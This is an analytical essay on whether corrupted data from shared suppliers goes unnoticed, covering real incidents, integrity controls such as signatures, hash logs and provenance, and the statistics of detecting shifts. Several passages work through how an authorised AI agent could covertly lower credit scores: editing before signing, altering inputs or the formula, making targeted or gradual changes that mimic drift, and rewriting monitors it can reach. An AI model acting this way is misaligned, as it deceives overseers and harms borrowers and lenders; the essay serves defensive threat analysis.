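OpenStreetMap is a world map that anyone can edit. Mapbox combines it with more than 100 other sources and supplies the result to other companies' apps. On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user changed the name of New York City to an antisemitic slur. Volunteers removed it within two hours and blocked the user, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). On 30 August, the slur appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and the app of the bicycle-hire service Citi Bike.

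The edit entered Mapbox's review process before the volunteers removed it. The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018) reports that Mapbox's AI system flagged the change and held it for a human to check, but a reviewer approved it by mistake on 16 August. *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (Villarreal, 2018) reports that the person who made the edit had attempted more than 80 changes, and that Mapbox blocked all the others.

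According to Gundersen's *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Mapbox's own account, the software marked the edit to New York's label as significant because New York is a major feature of the map. It did not mark the wording as an additional risk, because the slur contained a word that is common in legitimate place names, so the reviewer had no warning about the content. Gundersen acknowledged that the design had made one person a single point of failure.

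The slur went live at 08:30 UTC on 30 August (4:30 a.m. in New York) and stayed up for four hours. Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it, so it had probably been visible for about three hours by then. Copies stored on users' phones could have lasted longer. OpenStreetMap wrote that Mapbox supplied thousands of apps and websites, but no account gives the number of people who saw the label.

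This is the only deliberate alteration among the five incidents, and it had no known effect on anyone's decisions, since cyclists could still find bicycles. The vandal wanted people to notice the change, whereas someone trying to steer decisions would want to hide it. TechSpot describes a less obvious case from 2010, in which a vandal mapped a fake town and drew nonexistent streets across farms and forests. A driver unfamiliar with the area would have had little reason to doubt them.

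The case also shows that correcting data at its source does not correct the copies. OpenStreetMap had corrected its map almost three weeks before the apps displayed the slur.

### How quickly people noticed

Errors with more obvious effects were generally found sooner. Cloudflare's test detected the crash within minutes, while the wrong heart-risk scores went unnoticed for up to seven years. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and the organisations differed in how closely they watched their systems.

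A better explanation may be that only some users had something independent to compare the data with. Phone companies and observatories had their own clocks, and people who opened the map already knew what New York was called. A lender that received a score of 655 had no such reference. It could have bought a second bureau's score, but two bureaus can score the same person differently even when neither has made an error. A doctor who saw a risk of 9.6% also had no reference, since the calculator's purpose was to supply a number that the doctor could not estimate unaided.

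This would also explain why the GPS error is hard to classify as silent or loud, since the same corrupted number can be either depending on who receives it. The error went unnoticed at the control station but was obvious to any customer with a good clock.

Delays can continue after an error is noticed. Cloudflare's engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong but needed hours to trace it to the file. A silent error can take longer to assess than to fix. Equifax fixed its code within about three weeks and then spent months working out whom the error had affected.

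In all five incidents the bad data reached organisations that had no part in creating it, as the second premise predicts. But it did not always change what they did. Some GPS receivers ignored the expired numbers, some Cloudflare customers never used the bot score, and most borrowers were too far from a lender's cutoff for a few points to matter. A supplier's customer count is therefore an upper limit on how many customers the bad data affected, and the real figure may be much lower.

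### Errors that no list includes

These incidents are known because somebody found and published the errors. Any such list leaves out errors that nobody has found, which are likely to be the hardest to notice and the longest-lasting. A list compiled in March 2016 would have left out the heart-risk scores, even though some had been wrong for almost seven years. The known cases therefore make hidden errors look easier to discover than they are.

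There is some direct evidence of errors that went unnoticed. In March 2022 a coding mistake at Equifax, separate from the one that changed the scores, duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. According to the CFPB's order, the company discovered only while removing these duplicates that its systems had generated 10,000 more since at least January 2020. At Metsähovi, the first jump in GPS time occurred in a receiver that the monitoring program didn't check, so it set off no alarm.

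Companies also have little reason to publicise a silent error they found and fixed themselves. Equifax confirmed its wrong scores only after the press reported them. Other suppliers may have corrected similar mistakes without telling anyone outside the company.

The list also omits errors that suppliers caught. Each day in 2018, Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes and blocked around 50 acts of vandalism that came from OpenStreetMap, almost none of which made the news. The listed incidents show that corrupted data can spread, and that it can keep spreading for years. Calculating how often this happens would also require knowing how many errors suppliers stop and how many they never find.

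These cases also don't include an alteration that was both deliberate and covert, which the claim about AI agents requires. The manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, comes closer and belongs with the evidence on steering.

The table treats Cloudflare's two failures separately, because the same file had such different effects.

| Incident | Why it got through | Reach | How long it lasted | Who noticed, and when | Decisions changed |
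|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, crash | Weak checks on the company's own files | Not published | About 3 hours to the main fix | Automated test, after 3 minutes | None known; visitors saw error pages |
| Cloudflare, zero scores | Old proxy kept running | Not published | Up to about 3 hours | Not published | Websites with bot-blocking rules would have refused real visitors |
| GPS time | No effective check before upload; some receivers ignored the expiry date | Many thousands of clocks | Nearly 14 hours | Users within an hour; operators after about 8 hours | Equipment switched to backup clocks |
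| Heart-risk scores | Correct formula, wrongly filled in | Up to 270,000 patients | Up to 7 years | TPP, after up to 7 years | Some statin treatment; number unknown |
| Equifax scores | Test code in live use; credit reports still correct | About 4 million people | About 3 weeks | Equifax, within about 3 weeks | Possibly thousands of loan terms |
| Vandalised map | Reviewer approved a flagged edit | Several large apps | 4 hours | A customer, after about 3 hours | None known |

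## What checksums, signatures and provenance records prove

The bad data in all five incidents came from authorised writers. The third premise, that integrity controls accept the changes such writers make, follows almost directly from the definition of integrity. But each control covers a different part of the pipeline, and some limit what an authorised writer can do or hide.

To see how checksums, signatures and provenance records work, suppose the invented credit-score supplier sends out a small file with four scores: 662, 720, 581 and 698. The first belongs to the borrower who wants a car loan.

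### Hashes

The simplest check is a sum, which catches many accidental changes but is easy to get around deliberately. The four scores add up to 2,661, so a lender whose copy adds up to 2,654 knows that something has changed. However, someone who lowers the first score from 662 to 655 can restore the total by raising the last from 698 to 705.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that resists this kind of trick. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies several, including SHA-256. A program running SHA-256 pads the file, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes them one after another into a running result. The final result, called the digest, is 256 bits long whether the file holds four scores or 200 million. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest.

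The supplier publishes the digest of its file, and the lender calculates the digest of the copy it received. If the two match, the lender has the file that the supplier hashed. This only works if the lender gets the supplier's digest by a safe route. If the digest is sent with the file, anyone who alters the file on the way can calculate a new digest and replace the original.

The match also covers only changes made "since the digests were generated" (Dang, 2015, *Secure Hash Standard*). If the first score was already wrong by then, the digest matches the wrong score.

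### Signatures

A digital signature solves the problem of the swapped digest. The supplier has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it shares with everybody. Its software hashes the file and calculates the signature from the digest and the private key. The lender hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that digest. If even one score differs from the signed file, the check fails. An intruder can hash an altered file but cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

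According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so a supplier that had signed a score of 655 could not easily deny it later. All of this depends on the private key staying secret.

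A signature does not show whether the data was right, and it usually does not show who inside the supplier produced it, since a company's key can sign the work of hundreds of employees and programs. The supplier can also sign two versions of the file, one with 662 for most lenders and one with 655 for the car lender. Both signatures would be valid, and no lender would have a reason to ask about another's copy.

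### Hash trees and public logs

A hash tree lets many people check that they are looking at the same set of records. The supplier hashes each of its four records separately, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and then hashes the results in pairs:

g = hash(a, b)

h = hash(c, d)

root = hash(g, h)

Changing any of the four scores changes the root. The car lender needs only the first borrower's score, and the supplier should not send it the other three. So the supplier sends her record with *b* and *h*. The lender hashes the record to get *a*, combines *a* with *b* to get *g*, and combines *g* with *h* to get the root. If the result equals the root the supplier published, her record was in the file in exactly that form. For a file of 200 million records, the supplier would need to send at most 28 hashes with the record, which total less than a kilobyte.

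(A real supplier would have to add a random value to each record before hashing it. There are only a few hundred possible credit scores, so a lender that knew the second borrower's name could otherwise try them all until one produced *b*.)

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of web certificates that are built on hash trees. A certificate is a certification authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, its signature is still valid, so checking the signature won't reveal the error.

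The log makes bad certificates visible but doesn't prevent them. Authorities submit each new certificate to it and receive a signed timestamp in return. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack a timestamp, which forces authorities to use the log. Website owners, who are the most likely to recognise a bad certificate, monitor the log for certificates they never requested.

Outsiders can also check that the operator has added entries without changing old ones. Suppose the log held two records yesterday, and an observer saved its root, *g*. Today the log holds four records. The operator sends the observer *h*, and the observer combines it with the saved *g*. If the result is today's root, the first two records are unchanged. If the operator had altered the first record overnight, today's tree would contain a different *g*, and the operator could not feasibly find an *h* that combines with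 the saved *g* to give today's root.

Laurie and colleagues note that the method would work for any kind of data. A credit-score supplier could log a hash of every score, and each lender could check that the log contained the hash of the score it received. The supplier would then risk being caught if it sent one lender a special version or changed an old score after a complaint.

The comparison with certificates fails at the last step. A website owner knows which certificates it requested, but the borrower doesn't know what her score should be, so she could find 655 in the log and see nothing wrong. The operator could also show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem to other work, and until someone solves it, users have to trust the operator.

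### Provenance records

Groth and Moreau (2013), in *PROV-Overview*, define provenance broadly enough to include the people involved in producing the data. A record for the four scores might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Digest of the score file |
| Inputs | Digests of the account files from the lenders, June |
| Code | Scoring formula, version 12 |
| Author of version 12 | An AI agent, working for the modelling team |
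| Run | 30 June, 23:40, on the supplier's scoring server |

Software developers have the most experience with such records. SLSA is an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users, and its *Threats & mitigations* explains how a recipient should use these records. The recipient decides in advance where the code should come from and which settings the producer should use, then rejects any program whose record is missing, has an invalid signature or doesn't match. One example is a program built from an "experimental" branch of the code that the developers had not meant to release. A similar rule might have caught the test code behind Equifax's wrong scores if the record had identified it as test code.

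Signed records of a release's origin also help after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the compromise of Ultralytics, a Python project, because its releases carried these records. The blog post *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes another Python project, where attackers uploaded harmful releases directly. If that project had normally attached signed records, users whose software expected them would have noticed something odd.

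A provenance record can be correct even when the product is harmful. In May 2026, attackers published 84 harmful software packages with valid provenance records (SLSA, 2026). The records correctly named the project and the build system. SLSA explains that provenance shows what happened, and recipients must use their own policy to decide whether that was good enough.

Commentators disagreed about how much the specification was at fault. SANS Internet Storm Center said these were the first documented harmful packages on npm, the JavaScript package library, to have valid records at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replied that the build system did not meet Level 3's requirements, and that a system that met them would have blocked this attack. SLSA is probably right, but such a system wouldn't stop someone authorised to change the source code from adding harmful code. Level 3 makes it hard for outsiders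 to interfere with a build, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the source code meant well.

Version 1.0 of the SLSA specification did not cover changes by insiders. The current version, 1.2, adds records of how each change to the source code was made, including whether someone reviewed it, so that recipients can enforce approval rules. SLSA's draft threat list says that controls on writing and reviewing code probably can't stop a producer that intends to harm its customers.

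### Recomputation

A recipient who doesn't want to rely on records can sometimes repeat the calculation. Suppose the supplier published this much-simplified formula:

score = 620 − percentage of limit used + 12 × years of credit history − 40 × missed payments

The borrower uses 30% of her limit, has six years of credit history and has missed no payments, so her score is 620 − 30 + 72 − 0 = 662. A lender with the formula and her record can calculate this itself. If the supplier sends 655, the lender knows the score doesn't follow from the inputs, even if the signature is valid.

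Recomputation is the strongest of these controls against an authorised writer, but it only checks the step that the recipient repeats. If an agent changed the 12 in the published formula to 11, the supplier and the lender would both get 656, and the borrower would miss the cutoff of 660 even though every check agreed. Anyone who read the new formula could at least see the change. If the agent instead raised the borrower's balance from $1,200 to $1,900 before the lender received its copy of the record, both would get 644.5.

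The lender could catch the false balance if the borrower's bank had signed the figure when sending it. The supplier's staff and agents may have permission to write to the supplier's database, but they can't produce the bank's signature for $1,900. Signing data early therefore reduces the number of places where an authorised writer can change it unnoticed.

Recomputation requires the same inputs, the same code and a process that gives the same result each time. Many pipelines don't meet the last condition, for ordinary reasons. A formula that uses today's date gives a different answer tomorrow, unless the supplier records the date it used. An AI model that reads documents as one of the steps may extract different figures from the same page on different runs.

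In software, independent groups called rebuilders compile programs from the published source code on their own machines. SLSA explains that a problem in the original build system doesn't spread to theirs, so if the process is repeatable, a difference between the two results exposes the tampering. This method suits open-source code, whose inputs are all public, but is poorly suited to credit scoring, because the account files of 500 lenders are confidential and the formula is usually a trade secret. A lender with access to both would have little need for the supplier.

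The other obstacle is duplicated work. If all 500 lenders recalculated every score, the same calculations would be done 501 times, including the original run. One auditor could recalculate the scores for all of them in a single extra run. SLSA describes a similar arrangement for provenance, in which a trusted verifier checks the evidence and publishes a signed summary, because few organisations can check everything they depend on. The lenders would then have to trust the auditor, who would be another shared supplier.

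An auditor can also save money by recalculating only a random sample of the scores. If someone had altered one score in every 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one altered score, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. The auditor would almost certainly miss a change to a single borrower's score.

In principle, a supplier could prove that it had applied the formula correctly without revealing anyone's data. The essay on data integrity at Schneier on Security lists "verifiable computation on encrypted data" as a research priority, so lenders can't yet rely on it as a routine control.

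### Five ways for a score to go wrong

Damage in transit is the easiest error to detect. Computers commonly store the digit 6 as 00110110 and the digit 2 as 00110010, so a single flipped bit can turn 662 into 622. Every control described above detects this, and so would a plain sum.

If an outsider changes 662 to 655 after the supplier has signed the file, the file fails the signature check. A hash alone reveals the change only if the outsider couldn't also replace the published hash.

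Suppose an AI agent with write access changes the score at 11 p.m., and the supplier's system signs the night's file at midnight. The digest matches, the signature is valid and the log contains 655. If the agent made the edit through a system that keeps records, the provenance record may list it, but a legitimate correction would look the same. Only recomputing the score would show that 655 is wrong, and only if the agent has not also changed the inputs or the code.

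None of the controls detects data that is false at the source, such as the missed payment that the bank's clerk posted to the wrong account. The formula gives 622, and anyone who recalculates the score gets the same result. The provenance record helps only once someone suspects an error.

A fault in the code is nearly as hard to catch. TPP could have signed all of SystmOne's wrong heart-risk scores, and a clinic that reran the same software would have got the same wrong percentage. A clinic that used a separately written calculator would have seen the difference, unless that calculator had the same mistake.

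In the table, "yes" means that the check will fail if a recipient runs it. The entries apply to a supplier that signs both the root of its hash tree and its provenance records.

| Control | Damage in transit | Outsider's change after signing | Authorised agent's change before signing | False reading at the source | Fault in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes | Only if the digest came by a safe route | No | No | No |
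| Signature | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hash tree | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public log | Yes | Yes | No, but exposes special versions and later rewriting | No | No |
| Provenance record | Yes | Yes | Only if the change broke the expected process | No, but identifies the source | Only if the code version is unexpected |
| Recomputation | Yes | Yes | Only if the inputs and code are intact | No | No, if the code is the same |

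The third premise therefore holds for hashes, signatures and hash trees, and mostly for logs and provenance records. It is weakest where originators sign the inputs and outsiders can repeat the calculation. Suppliers that turn confidential inputs into scores with a secret formula give their customers neither protection, and they also have the most control over the numbers their customers receive.

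### The end-to-end argument

Engineers faced a version of this problem when they built the first computer networks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The first disk may return wrong data. The software, processor or memory of either machine may introduce an error during copying. The network may lose or change part of the file, or one of the computers may crash halfway.

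One way to deal with this is to strengthen each step separately. The other is to read the finished copy back from the second disk, compare its checksum with the original's, and start again if they differ. Saltzer and colleagues argue that the program needs this final check in any case, because a perfectly reliable network removes only one of the threats. Once the final check exists, the network's own checks no longer affect whether the result is correct.

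At MIT, several local networks were connected by machines called gateways, and each transfer from one gateway to the next had its own checksum. Programmers assumed that this made the whole route safe. Then one gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no checksum applied. The gateway then sent the corrupted data on with a valid checksum. The fault damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

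Checks along the way are still useful because they save time. If a network loses one message in 100 and a file takes 100 messages, the whole file arrives intact only 37% of the time. With 1,000 messages, it arrives intact less than once in 20,000 attempts. A program with only a final check would have to keep resending the whole file, so it makes sense for the network to catch most losses.

The faulty gateway accidentally changed data between two checks, and the second check then protected the changed version. An agent at a shared data processor could do the same deliberately. For example, a score supplier verifies the signature on a bank's file, calculates a score and signs the result. Both signatures are valid, but neither shows whether the score was calculated correctly.

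Applying the end-to-end argument depends on identifying the ends, which Saltzer and colleagues warn takes care. If the purpose is to move a file from the supplier to the lender, the ends are two disks and a checksum is sufficient. But the lender wants to know whether the borrower will repay. The ends are then her actual financial position and the loan decision, which the lender can't compare with a checksum. The final check is whether she repays, which the lender learns over several years and only if it gave her the loan.

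Other users are better placed to detect faults. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose audits for withdrawals from the wrong account also reveal faults in the underlying database. The bank can do this because its customers know roughly what they have spent. Similarly, the phone companies that had their own atomic clocks in 2016 could check GPS time against them.

Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, adds that trust matters in deciding where a check belongs. A user who trusts a supplier can reasonably leave some checks to it. Most customers of shared data processors do this, and it often works well, since a specialist may check more carefully than they could. It stops working when the same party makes a change and checks it.

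### What governments recommend and what developers use

Government agencies now recommend many of these controls for the data that trains and runs AI systems. The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025, jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to verify hashes when they store or move data, and to sign the original version of a dataset. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and the organisation should store it in a secure database as a new entry with the changes documented. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the database.

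The guidance also recommends keeping provenance records in a signed ledger that can be extended but not edited, partly so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This holds for existing entries, but a false new entry would look like any other, even though everyone could see it.

Signing each revision is more useful against an authorised agent, because an investigator who found one bad edit could then find all the others by the same author. However, the guidance refers to the "person" who made the change. An agent using an employee's login would sign as that employee, so an organisation would have to give each agent its own key to benefit fully.

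The agencies make fairly modest claims about whether data is accurate. They quote a statement that content credentials, a kind of provenance record for media files, don't show on their own whether content is "true". They advise buyers to ask suppliers for formal certification that data contains no known compromised material, but this doesn't cover compromises that nobody has found. They also point out that pages collected straight from the web have no original version to hash, which is mainly a problem for AI training.

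The agencies' advice on telling drift from attacks could help a patient attacker. They suggest that a gradual change in an AI system's accuracy is more likely to be drift, meaning that real-world data no longer matches the training data, and that an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible rule of thumb for sorting alarms, because most attackers want quick results. But someone who lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point each month would produce the pattern that the rule attributes to drift, though they would still have to get past statistical checks.

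The best figures on actual use come from open-source software. PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, introduced signed records of origin, called attestations, in late 2024. The forum announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations* reported that 20 of the 360 most popular packages used them at that point. In 2025, 17% of all uploads included one, according to PyPI's annual review (2025). That is roughly 660,000 of the more than 3.9 million new files that year.

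Convenience explains much of the growth. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature, said developers already using PyPI's automated publishing system probably wouldn't have to change anything. More than 50,000 projects now use that system. By 2024, PyPI had stopped supporting PGP, an older kind of signature.

Even so, about five uploads in six had no attestation, on a platform where the feature is free and often automatic. The 17% figure counts the records that publishers attached and doesn't show how many users checked them. The essay at Schneier on Security notes that integrity controls use computing power, can slow systems down and are especially hard to add to legacy software. Credit bureaus and risk platforms do not seem to publish similar figures, so a lender generally has to ask them which of these controls protect its scores.

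## How small a change can be and still escape notice

An authorised writer's change can pass every signature check and still fail the automatic tests for implausible values that most organisations run. The fourth premise, that small changes escape notice, depends on what those tests miss. A writer can keep a change inconspicuous by altering every record slightly or by altering only a few records.

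### The usual checks

*Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) lists the checks that European statistical agencies run, in order of how much information each one needs. The first checks cover format, such as whether the file has the right number of columns. The next cover the file's contents, such as whether codes come from an agreed list and whether the numbers of men and women add up to the total population. Later checks compare the file with earlier ones, for example by flagging any figure more than 10% away from the previous period's. The last checks compare the file with other sources, which helps only if those sources don't share its errors. Open Risk Manual's *Data Integrity Validation* gives a similar list for credit data and adds a check of the overall distribution for unexpected outliers.

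Suppose an agent at the invented credit-score supplier lowers the borrower's score from 662 to 655. The new score is a three-digit number in the normal range, so it passes the first two kinds of check. If her score last month was 662, a rule that allows changes of up to 10% would accept anything from 596 to 728. No total depends on her score, so checking totals would not reveal the change either.

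The checks accept 655 because they test whether a value is plausible. *Validation in the ESS* (Morente-Oria, 2026) defines validation as verifying whether a combination of values belongs to "a set of acceptable combinations", and that set can include false values as well as true ones.

More rules catch more errors. *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a trial with 16 faults. A basic set of rules caught all four faults in the keys that link records, three of six mixed faults, and none of the six faults of meaning (a loan that closes before it opens would be one). An expanded set written by people caught all 16, as did a set extended with a language model's help. But a rule catches only the errors that break it, and a wrong but plausible value, such as a score of 655, breaks no sensible rule.

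### Missing alarms and ignored ones

Even a large change can escape notice if nobody has set up a check. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (2026) describes an old data flow that began writing invalid records to an important shared table, marking every record as inactive and dropping about 3% of the rows. The errors reached 17 downstream applications and some reports to outside customers. According to a later review, the table had no alerts for late or missing updates.

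Many monitoring systems only check whether the software is running. In DNA sequencing, according to *BaseCamp* (2026), the programs that manage a pipeline report a crashed job at once but do not detect a job that finishes with wrong results. Laboratories often find such errors only after they have used the results. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified public failures of AI systems and found that 53% of those it could verify were silent. The true share is probably higher, because a list of known failures leaves out those that nobody noticed. The usual monitors track error rates, response times and availability, and a system that promptly returns wrong answers does well on all of them.

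Checks on the values themselves produce false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Meta set an alarm for any column of data whose share of filled-in values fell by more than 30%. Even this coarse alarm went off so often without good reason that the engineers silenced it and eventually abandoned the method. Engineers elsewhere described a similar problem in interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), and one said that people were "getting bombed with these alerts".

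Small changes can escape notice largely because a test sensitive enough to catch them would raise too many false alarms. Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands of columns. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on 10,000 columns, would raise 500 false alarms a day.

Shankar and colleagues built a system that detects corrupted data by grouping related columns and comparing each day's data with a longer history. On Instagram's data, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. However, the system counts data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs noticeably worse. That suits Meta's purpose, but it means the system is not meant to find changes too small to hurt a model's overall performance.

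### How many scores reveal a shift

If the agent edits the scoring formula so that everyone's score drops by three points, no single score looks odd. But the average also drops by three points, and a lender that sees enough scores can detect that.

The number of scores needed to detect a change depends on how much the scores vary. An average varies less than single scores do, because high and low scores partly cancel. If single scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, called the standard error. With *s* = 100 and 1,000 applicants a month, the monthly average typically moves about 3.2 points by chance.

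The lender sets its alarm to go off when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from normal, in either direction. Chance alone then triggers it 5% of the time. The lender also wants an 80% probability of catching a real shift of size *d*. In 80% of samples, chance leaves the average no more than 0.84 standard errors short of its shifted value, so that value has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the alarm line:

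d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s / √n

Solving for *n* gives the sample the lender needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

SAS's *Alternative Equation Formats*, a page from a statistical software manual, gives the same formula in general form. An exercise in the University of South Carolina's *STAT 513 Lec 05* involves bottles that should hold 500 ml, with a standard deviation of 2 ml. Detecting an average error of 1 ml takes a sample of 32 bottles, according to the formula.

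Credit scores vary far more relative to the shift. With *s* = 100 and *d* = 3, a lender needs about 8,700 applicants. The supplier's 500 lenders each use its score for 1,000 applications a month, so one lender would need almost nine months to collect that many. If all 500 pooled their data, they would have enough in about half a day.

| Drop in every score | Applicants needed | Time for one lender | Time for 500 lenders pooling data |
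|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 78,400 | 6.5 years | 5 days |
| 3 points | 8,700 | Almost 9 months | Half a day |
| 7 points | 1,600 | 7 weeks | 2 hours |
| 10 points | 780 | 3 weeks | 1 hour |

Because the formula squares *d*, a shift one third as large takes nine times as many applicants to detect. A stricter alarm also takes longer. If the lender wanted only one false alarm in 10,000 tests, it would need about 25,000 applicants, or just over two years of data, to detect the three-point drop.

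The lender has to combine the months to get these results. If it tested each month separately, the three-point drop would set off the alarm in only about 16% of months. The lender could instead use a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of the differences from normal. SAS's *XCHART Statement* recommends such charts for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and the three-point drop is within that range, at about 0.95 standard errors of this lender's monthly average. After nine months, the drop would have taken 27 points off the running total, while chance would typically move it by only 9 or 10.

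### When the normal average moves

The formula assumes that the lender knows its normal average and that nothing else changes it. The first assumption is reasonable for a lender with years of records. The second is much weaker, as figures from FICO (2026), whose scores most large US lenders use, show. (Its published score bands also imply a standard deviation of about 100.)

The average US score was 714 in April 2026, one point lower than a year earlier, and no state's average moved by more than two points. But the average for new car loans fell by seven points, from 723 to 716, which FICO considers consistent with lenders approving more low-scoring borrowers. A car lender whose average fell by three points could therefore easily attribute the fall to a change in its borrowers rather than to the supplier. Waiting nine months for more data wouldn't show which explanation was right, because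 the lender's mix of customers could change again. A sudden three-point fall in the national average would be much harder to explain away.

Banks do test for changes in their customers, but the standard test is too coarse for a shift this small. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index as the most widely used measure. The bank sorts customers into bands and compares the share in each band now, *P*, with the share when it built its model, *q*. It then adds up this quantity over all the bands:

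(P − q) × ln(P / q)

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the curve moves by *d* without changing shape, the index is approximately *d*²/*s*². The three-point drop would then give an index of about 0.001, a hundredth of the 0.1 threshold. Every score would have to move by about 32 points for the index to reach 0.1.

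Banks have a reason to use such a blunt test. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, two samples of 100,000 customers contain 50% and 50.5% men. A standard significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, yet most practitioners would consider the difference too small to matter. Lenders that pooled their data would have the same problem. They would detect a three-point drop within a day, but also many harmless changes, and someone would have to find the cause of each.

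### Who could pool the data

A supplier's wide reach makes a uniform change easier to detect, because every additional customer adds evidence. With one month of data, a single lender has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 9 points, while 500 lenders pooling their data would have the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 points. A larger lender can also detect smaller changes on its own. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, which would be enough to detect the three-point drop in that time.

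This advantage disappears if nobody examines the combined data. The supplier is the obvious one to do it, since it already has every score. But an agent that can change the scores might also be able to change the stored average or the monitoring program, so the monitor has to be somewhere the agent can't write to. It also has to keep its own record of what was normal before the change.

An outside body could detect such a change with very little data. Each lender would send it the number of applicants and their average score every month, and no borrower's record would have to leave the lender. A regulator or trade association could run this cheaply, although someone would still have to separate the supplier's errors from changes in the economy.

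FICO already publishes figures on credit scores twice a year, based on a representative sample of millions of credit files at one national bureau (FICO, 2026). A lasting shift in scores would probably appear in these figures, but perhaps months after lenders had started using the altered scores.

### Changes to a few chosen records

Pooling scores across lenders helps expose a uniform change, but it fails when the agent changes only a few scores. Suppose the agent lowers 20 of the car lender's 1,000 scores in a month by seven points each. The lender's average falls by 0.14 points. By the formula, detecting that drop requires 4 million applicants, which would take the lender more than 300 years to accumulate. Adding the other 499 lenders makes detection harder because their scores are correct, so the average over all 500,000 applicants falls by only about 0.0003 points.

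Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that if one customer characteristic shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the two shifts can cancel and leave the average score unchanged. An analyst who watches only the average will then wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Any error that raises some people's scores and lowers others' can have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

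Narrower tests help a little. The lender could count the applicants who score from 660 to 666, just above its cutoff, because they are the ones a seven-point drop would push below it. If the count is normally about 25, it varies by chance by about five either way. The lender would notice if the count fell to zero but not if it fell by two or three.

To find a targeted change reliably, someone has to compare individual records with the facts. The random audits described earlier could do this if the auditor also confirmed balances with the borrowers' banks, but the sample has to come from the affected lender. With 20 altered scores among the car lender's 1,000 applicants, a sample of 100 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. A sample of 100 from all 500,000 applicants would have a 0.4% chance. To protect every lender equally well, the auditor would have to check 50,000 files a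 month.

The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for targeted changes than for uniform ones. A uniform change can go unnoticed for months, but only because lenders' monitoring has a gap that they could close. No test based on averages can detect a targeted change, however much data the lenders collect.

### Errors that fit the equations

Some checks look for records that contradict each other, so they can find a single bad value without waiting for an average to move. Power grids have unusually strong checks of this kind, because electricity obeys known equations. A control centre uses readings from meters across the grid to estimate the grid's state, such as the voltages at its junctions. It has more readings than it needs for this. A standard test model with 300 junctions has 1,122 readings for 300 unknowns.

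The software finds the state that best fits all the readings and calculates what each meter should have shown in that state. The residual is the difference between the actual and calculated readings. If the residuals are too large overall, the software treats at least one reading as bad. This test usually catches a badly broken meter, because its readings don't fit those of neighbouring meters. But the threshold has to allow for ordinary meter noise, so small errors can pass.

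Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this test has a more basic limit. If the errors fit the equations, so that the readings together describe some other possible state of the grid, the residuals stay exactly the same no matter how large the errors are.

For example, a small ledger lists three loan balances and a total, and the check subtracts that total from the sum of the balances.

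| | Correct ledger | One figure changed | Two figures changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan A | $1,200 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Loan B | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Loan C | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stated total | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,700 |
| Sum minus stated total | $0 | $700 | $0 |

The check finds the mistake in the second ledger. The third ledger is equally wrong about Loan A but passes because its figures agree. Only one of the many different ledgers that would pass is true.

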